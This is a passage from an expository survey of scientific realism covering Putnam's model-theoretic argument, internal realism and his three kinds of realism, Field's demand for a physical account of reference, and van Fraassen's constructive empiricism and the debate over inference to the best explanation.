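Suppose the three objects are a cat (a), somebody's exclamation of "cat!" on seeing it (b), and a cherry (c), and let "R" mean "causes". Under the shifted interpretation, "A" stands for the exclamation, "B" for the cherry, and "causes" for some relation that holds between them. "A causes B" is therefore still true, although exclamations do not cause cherries. In the same way, a realist who writes "our words refer to the things that cause us to use them" has added a sentence to T, and a suitable reinterpretation will make that sentence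 true along with the others.

Lewis replied, as Michael Devitt and others already had, that this misunderstands the proposal. The realist requires the interpretation to conform to causation itself, not merely to make the sentences of the causal theory true. The cat caused the exclamation, so the shifted interpretation, which applies "is a cat" to something else, is wrong no matter which sentences it makes true.

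Putnam can still ask how the word "causation" in this reply came to refer to causation, and he can ask the same about the words in any further answer. Lewis admitted that the realist cannot win a debate under these rules, which favour the sceptic. But he thought she might still be right, because if causation fixes reference, it also fixes the reference of the word "causation". This is a good answer, because causation could have connected words with things before anyone described how, just as stomachs digested food before anyone had a theory of digestion.

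But Lewis's answer shows only that something could fix reference, not that causation does. Button notes that a causal account cannot explain how we refer to things that have no effects, such as numbers, if they exist, and that it is notoriously hard to say which causal connections fix reference. A cat causes someone to say "cat", but so do the light it reflects and the image on the speaker's retina.

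Lewis thought Putnam's answer was also tempting for a deeper reason. People tend to assume that they decide what their words refer to. If their decisions alone determined reference, they would have to express those decisions in words or thoughts, which Putnam could also reinterpret. Lewis concluded that reference must depend partly on something other than what we say and think.

### Natural properties

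Lewis's own suggestion, which he took from G. H. Merrill, was that some classes of things are better candidates than others for our predicates to refer to. Any collection of things forms a class, and most classes are arbitrary, such as the class containing one cherry, the Moon and half of the cats in Turkey. The better candidates are the few natural classes, whose members are objectively alike, such as the class of things made of silver. Lewis proposed that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best balances making the speakers' theory true with assigning natural classes to their words.

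If Lewis is right, an ideal theory T can be false. Suppose T is true only if "cow" refers to a jumble of things, while on another interpretation "cow" refers to a natural class and a few sentences of T are false. The second interpretation may be better, in which case T contains mistakes.

Lewis thought that naturalness comes in degrees. The most natural properties are those that physicists discover, such as mass and charge. The class of cats is less natural, because a definition of "cat" in terms of those properties would be very long. It is still more natural than an arbitrary collection of things, whose definition would be far longer. This helps a realist about theoretical entities, because it makes electrons better candidates for reference than cats are.

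Lewis's view requires the realist to believe that some ways of sorting things are objectively better than others, regardless of anyone's interests. Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Van Fraassen, in *Putnam's Paradox*, an essay that borrows Lewis's title, calls the position "anti-nominalism". Lewis answered that physicists already claim to discover such classes. That is a fair reply about whether natural classes exist, but it does not show that they help to determine what words mean. Lewis thought they did because he took Putnam's conclusion to be plainly false, so something had to constrain reference, and natural classes seemed the most promising candidate. He accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. W. V. Quine had asked whether a foreign word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits, and Lewis thought the parts were hardly less natural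 than the rabbits.

### Does the argument concern what exists?

Devitt (2009), in *Hilary and Me*, argues that even if all these replies fail and nothing fixes reference, this would tell us almost nothing about what exists. He defines realism as the view that most of the physical things that common sense and science recognise, such as stones, cats and atoms, exist independently of minds. This definition mentions neither truth nor reference. According to Devitt, the typical argument against realism assumes that our theories must be able to represent any independent reality. He rejects that assumption because there could be electrons even if our word "electron" did not refer to them. He adds that Putnam's challenge often seems to presuppose independent things, since Putnam asks which of them a word refers to.

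Lewis agreed that most of the realist's picture would survive Putnam's argument. Traditional anti-realists doubt that there is a world beyond our minds or that our words can refer to it, whereas Putnam's problem is that there are too many ways for our words to refer to it.

Button is less willing to separate the two questions. If Putnam has shown that someone cannot, on her own assumptions, refer to electrons, then she cannot make claims about electrons, even if she says that she is not talking about the word "electron". Devitt would answer that we know much more about stones and atoms than about how words refer, so if the two conflict, we should suspect the theory of reference. Perrin's evidence for molecules is better than the evidence for any theory of reference. But Devitt's answer supports only the claim that molecules exist. Convergent realists also claim that scientific terms refer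 and keep their referents, so they still need reference to be determinate.

### Internal realism

Putnam replaced metaphysical realism with what he called internal realism, whose central idea is that truth is idealised rational acceptability. A statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for finding out, so a statement can be justified now without being true. Sankey gives Putnam's example that people may once have been justified in accepting that the Earth is flat, but it was not flat then, because its shape has not changed. An ideal theory, however, cannot be false on this view, since its claims are by definition what ideal inquirers would accept.

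Putnam also expected the puzzle about reference to disappear. He followed the philosopher Michael Dummett in holding that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it. On this view, we can use the word "cow" without first matching it with a set of objects, and once we can use it, "'cow' refers to cows" is trivially true. Putnam thought that asking which of the many interpretations is right meant asking us to compare our language with the world from outside all languages, which he called a God's Eye point of view and which nobody can occupy.

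Sankey doubts that metaphysical realists need to occupy a God's-eye point of view. They propose their realism as a hypothesis about people and their surroundings, which they can do from an ordinary human position, just as psychologists study human perception while being human themselves.

Alan Musgrave raised a more serious objection to theories of truth like Putnam's. "Electrons exist" is true if and only if electrons exist. If truth is ideal acceptability, it follows that electrons exist if and only if people would be justified, under ideal conditions, in accepting that they do. Musgrave concluded that the existence of electrons would then depend on thought, which is idealism. The equivalence alone is compatible with realism, since ideal inquirers might be very good at detecting electrons. But Putnam held that truth consists in being acceptable, which suggests that electrons exist because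 ideal inquirers would accept that they do. He wrote in 1981 that "'objects' do not exist independently of conceptual schemes". Devitt objects that on such a view there would have been no dinosaurs or stars if there had been no people or similar thinkers.

### Three objects or seven?

Putnam had a further reason for saying that objects depend on conceptual schemes. He thought that two descriptions can seem to contradict each other and yet be equally correct, which he called conceptual relativity. *Putnam and Physical Realism* discusses his best-known example. Imagine again a world of three individuals, a, b and c. A logician in the style of Rudolf Carnap counts three objects. Another logician follows the Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski, who held that any individuals taken together form a further object, their sum. She counts seven:

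a, b, c, a+b, a+c, b+c, a+b+c

"There are exactly three objects" is true in Carnap's scheme and false in Leśniewski's. Putnam held that neither logician is mistaken, and that there is no further fact about how many objects there really are. In his view, we choose what to count as an object, and the world then determines how many there are.

Similar cases arise in physics. In 1976 Putnam pointed out that physicists can treat fields as objects, or can describe the same phenomena using only particles that act on one another at a distance. He later gave the example of quantum systems that physicists can describe as made up either of bosons or of fermions, the two basic families of particles. Physicists do not think that one description is right and that they have yet to find out which. If these descriptions really are equivalent, the answer to "Does this system contain fermions?" depends on the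 description used, although the system itself is independent of us.

Conceptual relativity is a good reason to give up the idea of a fixed totality of objects with a single complete description, but a poor reason to think that minds make objects. Carnap's logician, who counts three individuals, can say that there are seven ways to choose one or more of them. Leśniewski's logician, who counts seven objects, can say that exactly three of them have no smaller parts. The two agree about the world and differ over what to call an object. *Putnam and Physical Realism* adds that some claims should hold in every correct theory, however it counts objects. One is that the Earth is roughly spherical, which a realist can regard as true without qualification.

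Many realists had never accepted the theses that conceptual relativity threatens. Ian Hacking, whom Sankey cites, held that his wooden table and its atoms both exist independently of minds, that the table is not identical with any set of atoms, and that there is no fixed totality of objects. Hartry Field denied that there is only one true and complete description of the world, since other creatures might use concepts that we cannot define. Putnam replied that a metaphysical realist is committed to there being only one anyway. If there is a definite set of objects with definite properties, we can imagine an ideal language with a name for each object and a predicate for each property, and its true sentences would be the one complete description. But this reply works only against realists who accept a fixed totality of objects, which Hacking rejected.

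### What Putnam gave up

Putnam abandoned internal realism in about 1990. By then he was describing ideal conditions in much more ordinary terms. For example, the ideal conditions for finding out whether there is a chair in his study are to be in the study, in good light and with normal eyesight, and to look. But if ideal conditions are like this, a claim could be true even though nobody could ever be in a position to verify it. One example is the claim that there is no life anywhere except on Earth.

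He also came to see that his argument against metaphysical realism applied to his own view. Internal realism depends on claims about what people would accept under ideal conditions. If nothing fixes the interpretation of "cat" or "causes", nothing fixes the interpretation of those claims either, and truth can depend only on the thinker's own experience. This is solipsism, the view that nothing exists beyond one's own mind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017) reports that he gave up internal realism when he concluded that defining truth by verification amounts to solipsism and is incoherent. He later adopted a direct realist theory of perception, on which people see cats and tables themselves, not mental images of them.

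Putnam's 1981 argument that we cannot be brains that have always been in vats does not depend on internal realism. Such a brain's word "vat" would have no causal connection with real vats, so it would refer, if to anything, to something in the images that a computer produces for the brain. The brain's thought "I am a brain in a vat" would therefore be false. Putnam was using causation to limit what words can refer to, as his critics had wanted to do. Lewis objected that a brain could avoid this error and still be badly deceived about other things.

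By 2007 Putnam was willing to call himself a metaphysical realist again. In *Naturalism, Realism, and Normativity*, Putnam (2015) rejected every form of verificationism, including internal realism. He insisted that our claims about the world are true or false, not merely successful or unsuccessful by our standards of evidence, and that the terms in those claims typically refer to real entities. But he did not return to the idea of a single correct description. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still regarded equivalent descriptions as fundamental to science.

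Button notes that in 2012 Putnam also acknowledged that he should not have called his target "metaphysical realism", because people can be realists and do metaphysics without accepting everything he had attacked. For years he had been impatient with critics who said he had not refuted their form of metaphysical realism, but in an autobiographical essay of 2015, the year before he died, he wrote that he now sympathised with them.

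## Putnam's three kinds of scientific realism, 1982

Putnam's "Three Kinds of Scientific Realism", published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1982, distinguishes materialist, metaphysical and convergent realism. Philosophers had called all three "scientific realism", so anyone who rejected one could seem to be rejecting the others. Putnam rejected materialist and metaphysical realism but accepted convergent realism. According to El-Mawas, convergent realism is the only one of the three that philosophers of science still debate under the name "scientific realism".

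Putnam had been uneasy about the name "scientific realism" for years. In *What Is "Realism"?*, he called his position simply "realism", because the longer name reminded him of nineteenth-century materialism and of "village atheism". Bastianelli notes in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument* that Putnam also wrote, in the introduction to a 1975 volume of his papers, that by realism he did not mean materialism.

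By 1982 Putnam had set out his case against metaphysical realism, above all the model-theoretic argument. El-Mawas reports that he supported convergent realism by arguing that electrons exist in every sense in which chairs or sensations exist. He rejected the positivists' attempt to translate claims about electrons into claims about observations, and he denied that talk about chairs is an indirect way of talking about electrons. The comparison also counts against anyone who thinks that only the particles are real and the chair is a convenient fiction.

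El-Mawas objects that the comparison between chairs and electrons depends on a theory of perception that Putnam later gave up, that people are directly aware only of their own sensations. On his later view, people see chairs themselves but still don't see electrons, so they know of chairs more directly. This is a fair point about how we know of chairs and electrons, but Putnam's claim was about what it is for them to exist. "Exists" can mean the same thing for both even if a person sees the chair and only infers the electron.

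Putnam used a similar argument against the philosopher A. J. Ayer in 1984. Putnam asked why anyone should find it more credible that only sensations exist in their own right than that the world is roughly as science and common sense describe it. To avoid returning to Berkeley's idealism, Ayer had to explain what links language to the world. Materialists have the same problem, which Hartry Field had stated most clearly.

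### Field's demand for a physical account of reference

A materialist realist thinks that all facts are physical, so the fact that "electron" refers to electrons must be physical too. In his 1972 paper "Tarski's Theory of Truth", Field asked what sort of physical fact this could be.

The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s how to define truth for a formal language. The definition first states what each name stands for and what each predicate applies to. It then gives rules for working out whether longer sentences are true. For a language with only two names, the part about names could be:

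*N* refers to *x* if and only if *N* is "Paris" and *x* is Paris, or *N* is "Rome" and *x* is Rome.

This is correct, and it mentions only words and cities. Field complained that it is just a list. It does not explain what connects the word "Paris" with Paris, and it does not help with a third name.

Field compared reference with chemical valence, the number that measures an element's power to combine with others. Hydrogen has valence 1 and oxygen has valence 2, so a molecule of water contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Nineteenth-century chemists could have defined valence with a list: an element has valence *n* if and only if it is hydrogen and *n* is 1, or it is oxygen and *n* is 2, and so on through the elements. But the list would not have shown that valence was a physical property. Physicists later showed this by explaining valence in terms of the atom's outer electrons.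 If no such explanation had been possible, Field argued, scientists would have had to give up either valence or the idea that chemical facts are physical.

He thought that materialists needed a similar explanation of reference, and the causal account that Kripke and Putnam were developing looked like the beginning of one. Richard Rorty wrote in the London Review of Books that Putnam recommended a physicalistic theory of reference in 1975 and recanted in 1976. Putnam could recommend such a theory while also saying in 1975 that his realism was not materialism, because someone can hope for a physical account of reference without claiming that every fact is physical.

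Field's demand on materialists is reasonable, because speakers are organisms, their words are sounds and marks, and physics has explained many things that once seemed to lie outside it. Putnam himself, writing with Paul Oppenheim in 1958, had argued that scientists might eventually explain social groups by the behaviour of living things, living things by their cells, and so on down through molecules and atoms to elementary particles. They offered this as a working hypothesis based on the direction science was taking.

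### What physics might leave out

Putnam gave up this programme in the 1960s. He came to think that explanation, reference and justification cannot be reduced to physics, and he developed separate arguments about each.

Putnam's best-known example about explanation dates from 1973. A board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide passes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and the board are rigid and the diagonal of the peg's face, about 1.33 inches, is wider than the round hole. Suppose a physicist calculates the possible movements of every particle in the peg and the board, and deduces that the peg never gets through the round hole. The deduction may be correct, but it hides the reason, which would be the same if the peg were steel instead of wood. Putnam concluded that the explanation lies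 in the geometry, not in the particle physics.

A materialist can accept this, because the size and rigidity of the peg depend entirely on its particles. Any two pegs that were alike particle for particle would fit the same holes. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. The facts about pegs supervene on the physical facts if pegs cannot differ without differing physically. The example counts against the 1958 programme of explaining everything by its smallest parts, but not against the weaker claim that the physical facts fix all the others. However, the weaker claim does not satisfy Field's demand, because saying that the physical facts somehow make "electron" refer to electrons does little to explain how they do so.

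Putnam's argument about reference starts from the materialist's usual answer, that causation connects words to things. In "Why There Isn't a Ready-Made World", another 1982 essay, he imagined a visitor from Venus who sees a forest fire and says that the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere caused it. We would blame a careless camper and treat the oxygen as a background condition. The fire needed both, and nothing in the laws of physics makes either one *the* cause. We choose the campfire because oxygen is normal here and we want to know what made this day different. So if a word refers to whatever causes us to use it, its reference depends partly on what people find relevant, and relevance is something the materialist was supposed to explain in physical terms.

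A materialist might reply that the campfire and the oxygen both have their effects regardless of what anyone finds relevant, and that we only need to state in physical terms which sort of causal connection matters for reference. Such a statement would be enough, but no proposal has won general acceptance. Putnam's account of how terms keep their referents makes the task harder. He held that Bohr's early uses of "electron" referred to electrons because Bohr would have accepted a reasonable correction of his description, so a physical definition of reference would also have to define "reasonable" in physical terms.

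The obvious naturalistic account of justification is that a belief is justified if the method that produced it is reliable, so that it nearly always leads to true beliefs. In "Why Reason Can't Be Naturalized", also from 1982, Putnam asked readers to suppose that the Dalai Lama is in fact infallible about faith and morals. Someone who believes everything the Dalai Lama says on these subjects is using a perfectly reliable method, but their beliefs are not rational if their only reason for trusting him is that he claims to be infallible.

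The example works against the simple proposal, though a defender of reliability could add conditions, such as requiring that the believer have no reason to doubt the method. Putnam's more general reason was that standards of justification are values. Rochefort (2022) explains in *Hilary Putnam et la question du réalisme* that Putnam thought any picture of the world rests on a system of values as well as on factual beliefs, and that a strictly physicalist account cannot do without those values. When physicists prefer a simple and coherent theory to a messy one that fits the same data, they are judging how people *ought* to reason. A complete physical description of their brains would include that judgement without showing whether it was a good one.

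These arguments show that materialists have not produced the reductions they need, and give some reason to expect the search to be difficult, but they do not prove that it must fail. A chemist in 1870 could have correctly argued that nobody yet had any idea how to reduce valence to physics. Field himself later favoured a different approach, on which "'Paris' refers to Paris" is close to trivial and there may be no underlying relation to discover. If that is correct, reference is neither a gap in physics nor a reason to believe in something non-physical.

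Putnam was not proposing anything supernatural either. In 2015 he called his outlook "liberal naturalism", which he contrasted with attempts to force every field's explanations into a model taken from one science.

### Holding one kind of realism without the others

The three kinds of realism are logically independent. A chemist who believes in electrons can be a convergent realist and still reject materialism, either because she also believes in immaterial souls or because she thinks, as Putnam did, that what a word means is not a physical matter.

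A materialist can also reject convergent realism. He may be certain that everything is physical but expect future physicists to give up electrons, as chemists gave up phlogiston, and adopt a theory of quite different physical things. Paul Feyerabend came close to this position in the early 1960s, when he defended materialism but denied that scientific terms keep their meanings from one theory to the next.

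Metaphysical realism is just as easy to separate from the others. Someone may be sure that the world has exactly one complete description and that humans will never discover any of it. Field, a materialist, denied that there is only one such description.

Even so, some combinations of these views create problems that the views don't have separately. A philosopher who holds both that scientific terms refer and that all facts are physical has to meet Field's demand for an explanation of reference. A convergent realist who isn't a materialist can leave reference unexplained, at least for now.

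El-Mawas does not accept that scientific and metaphysical realism are independent. He argues that any scientific realist must hold that there is a world independent of minds and that we can make true claims about it. But he uses "metaphysical realism" here to mean only that minimal claim. The view Putnam criticized in 1982 also included a fixed totality of objects and a single complete description, and a person can believe in electrons without believing in either.

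The following table sets out where some of the participants stood. A dash means that there is no clear evidence of the person's view.

| | Materialist realism | Metaphysical realism | Convergent realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, 1958 | Accepts as a working hypothesis | — | — |
| Field | Accepts (1972) | Denies a single complete description | — |
| Putnam, 1975 | Denies that this is what he means by realism | Disputed | Accepts |
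| Boyd | — | Accepts a mind-independent world | Accepts |
| Van Fraassen, 1980 | — | — | Accepts theories without believing what they say about unobservable things |
| Putnam, 1982 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Devitt | — | Accepts mind-independent things, but leaves truth and reference out of realism | Believes in atoms and other posits |
| Putnam, 2015 | Rejects | Accepts an independent world, but not a single description | Accepts that terms typically refer |

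Scholars disagree about whether Putnam was ever a metaphysical realist in the sense he later attacked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Putnam and Boyd in the 1970s a strong realism, according to which the world is determinate and independent of minds and language, and theories are true partly because their concepts correspond to real properties. Rochefort thinks Putnam never believed in a unique correspondence between words and the world, because he finds a view close to internal realism in a lecture on truth that Putnam gave in 1960. Both may be partly right, since Putnam wrote little about truth before 1975 and could have defended scientific theories without settling what their truth consists in.

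### Existence, literal reading and belief again

Philosophers now usually divide scientific realism differently, by the three questions that arose about atoms: whether a mind-independent world exists, whether to take theories literally, and whether to believe them. Rochefort calls the realist's answers metaphysical, semantic and epistemological realism.

The term "metaphysical realism" has two meanings, and Rochefort blames this for a common mistake. Scientific realism now includes a thesis with that name, so readers who heard that Putnam had rejected metaphysical realism in 1976 concluded that he had given up scientific realism. But that thesis is only that there is an independent reality, and Putnam was attacking the much stronger claim that our words correspond to this reality in exactly one way.

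Putnam's division does not distinguish between reading a theory literally and believing it. Percy Bridgman, who defined a scientific term by the operations used to measure it, did not take talk of unobservable things literally. Van Fraassen does take it literally but thinks that scientists can accept a theory without believing it. Putnam's division groups both among those who are not convergent realists, although they disagree about what physicists mean.

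Putnam's division also fails to separate two very different reasons for rejecting metaphysical realism. A constructivist may reject it because she thinks scientists in some sense make the world they describe, while a physicist may reject it only because he thinks a description in terms of fields and one in terms of particles can both be complete.

The usual division also has gaps. It does not cover whether everything is physical, so Field and a chemist who believes in souls can give the same answers to its three questions. It also leaves out the history of science. Two people can agree that there is an independent world, that theories describe it and that today's theories are approximately true, but disagree about whether earlier scientists were already talking about the same things. If one thinks Franklin and Bohr were right about a good deal and the other thinks scientists only recently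 began to get anything right, only the first is a convergent realist. An argument from past failures would challenge their views in different ways.

Boyd used a division in 1983 that fills some of these gaps. He distinguished four theses:

1. Theoretical terms purport to refer, so we should read theories literally.
2. Ordinary scientific evidence can confirm that theories are approximately true, and often does.
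3. Mature sciences make progress by getting closer to the truth.
4. The reality that theories describe is largely independent of our thoughts about it.

Boyd could then say exactly where his opponents disagreed with him. Van Fraassen accepts thesis 1. Thomas Kuhn may accept theses 1 to 3 but rejects thesis 4, because he thinks scientists partly construct the reality they describe. Even thesis 3 is limited on his view, since theories get closer to the truth only within one scientific tradition. J. J. C. Smart, a realist, rejects thesis 2 because he thinks we need philosophical arguments as well as scientific evidence to justify believing in theoretical entities. Boyd's list still leaves out the question of whether everything is physical, but it separates reading theories literally from believing them, and it includes progress.

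### Was Putnam always a scientific realist?

Historians of philosophy often divide Putnam's career into three periods: scientific realism until 1976, internal realism until about 1990, and a realism of common sense afterwards. Putnam disliked this account. Bastianelli quotes him as writing in a 2012 book, "I have always regarded myself as a scientific realist". Putnam added that he was not only a scientific realist, because he thought that ethics, for example, is also knowledge. El-Mawas takes the claim to be about convergent realism, which would mean that Putnam held that view throughout his internal realist period. Rochefort notes that twenty years earlier Putnam had told an interviewer that he more or less agreed with two philosophers who thought he had not changed his mind very much.

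Putnam had certainly changed his mind about the label. Bastianelli observes that when Putnam restated the miracle argument in 2012, he wrote "scientific realism" where he had once written just "realism". But he may have held the same view all along.

Several pieces of evidence support this reading. In his 1976 address, Putnam used "internal realism" as a name for the empirical theory he was defending, not for a replacement. In a 1994 passage that Rochefort quotes, he said the term had stood for a kind of scientific realism he had already accepted for some years. And his 1982 paper, in which he accepts convergent realism, comes from the middle of the period in which he is supposed to have abandoned it.

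By 1981, however, "internal realism" also included, as Sankey notes, Putnam's theory of truth as ideal acceptability and his claim that objects depend on conceptual schemes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* adds that Putnam had earlier presented realism as an explanatory hypothesis comparable to a scientific theory, but did not intend internal realism to be a theory at all. This account does not fit the 1976 address, though it fits some of his later writing.

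Rochefort answers that none of this conflicts with scientific realism. On his reading, the internal realist still believes in an independent reality and thinks that theories describe it and are mostly on the right track. She adds only that we describe reality using concepts we have chosen and could have chosen differently.

This is convincing about concepts but less so about truth. A convergent realist says that mature theories succeed because they are approximately true. If truth is what people would accept under ideal conditions, this means that theories succeed because they are close to what ideal inquirers would accept. That seems backwards. Perrin's measurements agreed because there are molecules, and ideal inquirers would accept that there are molecules because of evidence like Perrin's.

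An internal realist could reply that she does not need the word "true" to explain anything. She can say as sincerely as anyone else that resin grains jiggle because molecules hit them, and she can give similar explanations of the success of genetics or electronics, one at a time. But she loses the general explanation of why science succeeds that Putnam offered in 1975. So his claim of continuity holds for his belief in electrons and his view that scientific terms refer, but not for his account of what makes a theory true, which changed when he adopted the theory of ideal acceptability and again when he gave it up.

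## Accepting a theory without believing in its unobservable entities, from 1980

Putnam changed his account of truth around 1980 but went on believing in electrons. Bas van Fraassen, by contrast, raised no objection to the realist's account of truth in *The Scientific Image* (1980), but argued that scientists can do everything they now do without believing that electrons exist.

Van Fraassen called this view constructive empiricism. Scientific realists, as he describes them, think that science aims at a literally true story about the world and that to accept a theory is to believe it. He thinks that science aims only at empirical adequacy, and that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*).

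A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things are all true. This includes claims about observable events that nobody will see, so believing that a theory is empirically adequate goes well beyond the evidence. Someone who accepts the kinetic theory of gases as empirically adequate believes that thermometers, gauges and the images in Perrin's microscope will always behave as the theory implies, but she need not have any opinion about whether molecules exist.

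### How this differs from instrumentalism

Unlike instrumentalists and positivists, van Fraassen reads "gases consist of molecules" literally, as true only if molecules exist. He therefore does not need to translate theoretical terms into observational ones. He can also agree with Putnam that virologists use "virus" to talk about viruses, and denies only that they must believe in viruses to do virology.

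Van Fraassen also rejected Carnap's division of the scientific vocabulary. In *To Save the Phenomena* (1976), he argued that removing the theoretical words from a theory does not leave a description of the observable world. For example, "there are things too small to see" contains no theoretical words but is not about observable things.

Van Fraassen divided objects, rather than words, into observable and unobservable, using models like those in Putnam's argument against metaphysical realism. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model of some theory contains billiard balls and molecules, and the predicate "is elastic" applies to both. Removing the molecules leaves a smaller structure containing only the billiard balls, their properties and their relations. The theory is empirically adequate if everything observable in the world fits into the observable part of at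 least one of its models.

Accepting a theory also involves a commitment to work with it. A scientist who accepts the kinetic theory uses it to design experiments and answer questions, and bets that new phenomena will fit it. This is why she can talk about molecules without believing in them. Richard Healey objected in 2019 that scientists accept theories they know do not fit all the phenomena. A constructive empiricist can reply that acceptance comes in degrees, and that such scientists believe their theories fit most of the phenomena.

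On van Fraassen's view, a physicist may believe in molecules, but physics does not require that belief. The aim of science may differ from the aims of scientists, just as the aim of chess is checkmate even for someone who plays to please her uncle.

### Newton's absolute velocity

Van Fraassen's best-known example of the difference between truth and empirical adequacy comes from Newton, who thought that bodies move through an absolute space that exists independently of them. Let T(v) be Newton's laws of motion and gravitation plus the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through absolute space at a constant velocity v. Newton supposed this centre was at rest, so his own theory was T(0).

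Suppose that T(0) correctly gives the position xᵢ(t) of each body i at each time t. To get the corresponding description for T(v), we add the same motion to every body:

xᵢ′(t) = xᵢ(t) + vt

The distance between any two bodies stays the same, because vt cancels when we subtract one position from the other. Every velocity changes by v, so relative velocities stay the same too. Accelerations do not change, because v is constant. Gravitational forces depend only on masses and distances, so Newton's laws still hold in the new description. Since astronomers can observe only how bodies move relative to one another, no astronomical observation can distinguish T(0) from T(v).

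There are infinitely many of these theories, one for each value of v. At most one of them is true, but if one is empirically adequate, they all are. Someone who accepts Newtonian physics but believes only that it is empirically adequate therefore does not have to choose a value for v.

Philosophers call this situation underdetermination. Newton-Smith and Lukes (2012), in *The Underdetermination of Theory by Data*, describe it as the existence of theories that are logically incompatible but empirically equivalent. Many anti-realists argue that if every theory has rivals that agree with it about everything observable, and evidence cannot favour one over another, then we never have reason to believe one rather than the others.

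Realists can answer that the Newtonian theories differ only over absolute velocity. Newton's laws need accelerations but not absolute velocities, so a physicist can drop absolute velocity and keep the rest of the theory. Physicists can't drop electrons from the theory of the electron so easily. Critics doubt that every theory has serious rivals that are empirically equivalent to it, and complain that the usual examples are toy cases or logical tricks.

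In another reply, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that theories may be empirically equivalent only for a time. Physicists derive predictions from a theory together with other assumptions, and those assumptions change. In the nineteenth century many physicists thought that light travelled at a fixed speed through an ether. If the ether is at rest in absolute space, measurements of light should reveal how fast the Earth is moving through it. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second. According to T(0), that is also its speed through the ether, but if the solar system is moving at 200 kilometres per second, the Earth's speed could be as high as 230. Someone could restore the equivalence by supposing that the ether moves with the solar system, but the rivals would then be larger theories, and further discoveries might distinguish between them.

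Underdetermination is also a poor argument for constructive empiricism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Gideon Rosen pointed out in 1994 that present evidence cannot distinguish "this theory fits all observable phenomena" from "this theory fits everything observed so far". If that made belief unjustified, nobody could justifiably believe that a theory is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen has said he does not rely on the argument. He thinks people may rationally hold beliefs that go beyond their evidence, as long as those beliefs are consistent and coherent.

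Van Fraassen argues that believing a theory is true takes a greater risk than believing it is empirically adequate, and he sees nothing in science that requires the greater risk. Realists take Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, for instance, as a discovery about an unobservable particle. Van Fraassen says that atomic theory had left the value of this charge open, and that Millikan used an observable regularity to fill it in.

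Realists often say that simple theories are more likely to be true, but van Fraassen thinks that simplicity only makes a theory more convenient. There is some evidence that people overrate simplicity, though there may sometimes be good reasons to favour simple explanations. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo reported in 2007 that people preferred to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease instead of two. Most chose the two diseases only when told that the pair was ten times as common as the single disease.

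### Do failed theories explain the success of the rest?

Putnam had claimed in the miracle argument that only realism explains the success of science. Van Fraassen replied by comparing theories with mice. A Darwinian can explain why mice run from cats by saying that the mice that did not run died out, without assuming that a mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. He wrote that theories also face "a jungle red in tooth and claw". Scientists discard the ones that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones are successful.

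Peter Lipton objected that selection explains why we hold successful theories, but not why those theories succeed. If a club admits only people with red hair, the rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why a particular member, such as Anna, has it. Her genes explain that. Stathis Psillos compared approximate truth to the genes, as the underlying feature that makes a theory successful whether or not anyone selects it for success.

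The objection is correct, so the selection and realist explanations could both be right. But it does not establish that all successful theories are approximately true, since some may succeed for other reasons. Ptolemy's astronomy correctly predicted that planets sometimes appear to move backwards, although it put a motionless Earth at the centre. In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave explains this success by the similarity of some details of Ptolemy's system to the Copernican one. This is a realist explanation, but it relies on the truth of Copernicus's theory, not Ptolemy's.

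Selection also fails to explain novel predictions. Many possible theories would fit all the data so far but make false predictions later, and discarding theories that have already failed does not rule these out. Van Fraassen said that the surviving theories had latched on to actual regularities in nature, which would explain why they keep working. But this is close to saying that they are empirically adequate, and Musgrave objects that a theory's empirical adequacy cannot explain itself.

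Van Fraassen can answer that explanation has to stop somewhere. Realists stop at fundamental laws, so he may stop at observable regularities. In quantum mechanics, physicists no longer insist on explaining the correlations they have found between distant particles. However, Musgrave thinks only that we should not refuse a good explanation when we have one, not that everything has an explanation. Whether having a good explanation is a reason to believe it depends on inference to the best explanation, which van Fraassen also rejects.

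### The best of a bad lot

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), van Fraassen argued that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Scientists can compare only the theories they have, and the true one may not be among them. The astronomers who proposed the planet Vulcan could not have chosen general relativity instead, because nobody had thought of it.

Suppose the evidence makes theory A 99 times as probable as its only known rival, B. If the true theory must be A or B, then A has a probability of 99%. But if there is a 90% chance that the true theory is one nobody has thought of, A and B share the remaining 10%, and the probability of A is only 9.9%. We cannot learn which of these situations we are in by comparing A with B. Kyle Stanford later argued from the history of science that scientists have often been in the second situation.

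Lipton replied in 1993 that van Fraassen could not consistently grant that scientists rank theories reliably while denying that they have any reason to expect a true one among their candidates. Reliable ranking requires background beliefs that are mostly true, or nearly so. A biologist who compares two theories of a disease, for example, relies on beliefs about lenses, stains and cells, and her rankings would be unreliable if most of those beliefs were false. Scientists arrived at these background beliefs by ranking earlier candidates, so those candidates must often have included approximately true theories.

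Lipton's reply is strong against someone who accepts that scientists reliably judge which theories are closer to the truth, but van Fraassen need not accept that. He can say that scientists are good at judging which theories fit observable things, and that this requires only empirically adequate background beliefs. The reply also leaves open how good the candidate theories are in a new field, where scientists have few background beliefs to rely on.

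Musgrave defends inference to the best explanation in a different way, by weakening its conclusion. He says it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation, even though it may be false. If we later find out that there was no mouse in the kitchen, we were wrong to believe there was one, but not unreasonable. He is right about the mouse, but the rule should also require that the explanation be good enough. Musgrave mentions the hypothesis that Martians put marine fossils on mountain-tops to surprise us. Believing this would not become reasonable merely because nobody had thought of a better explanation.

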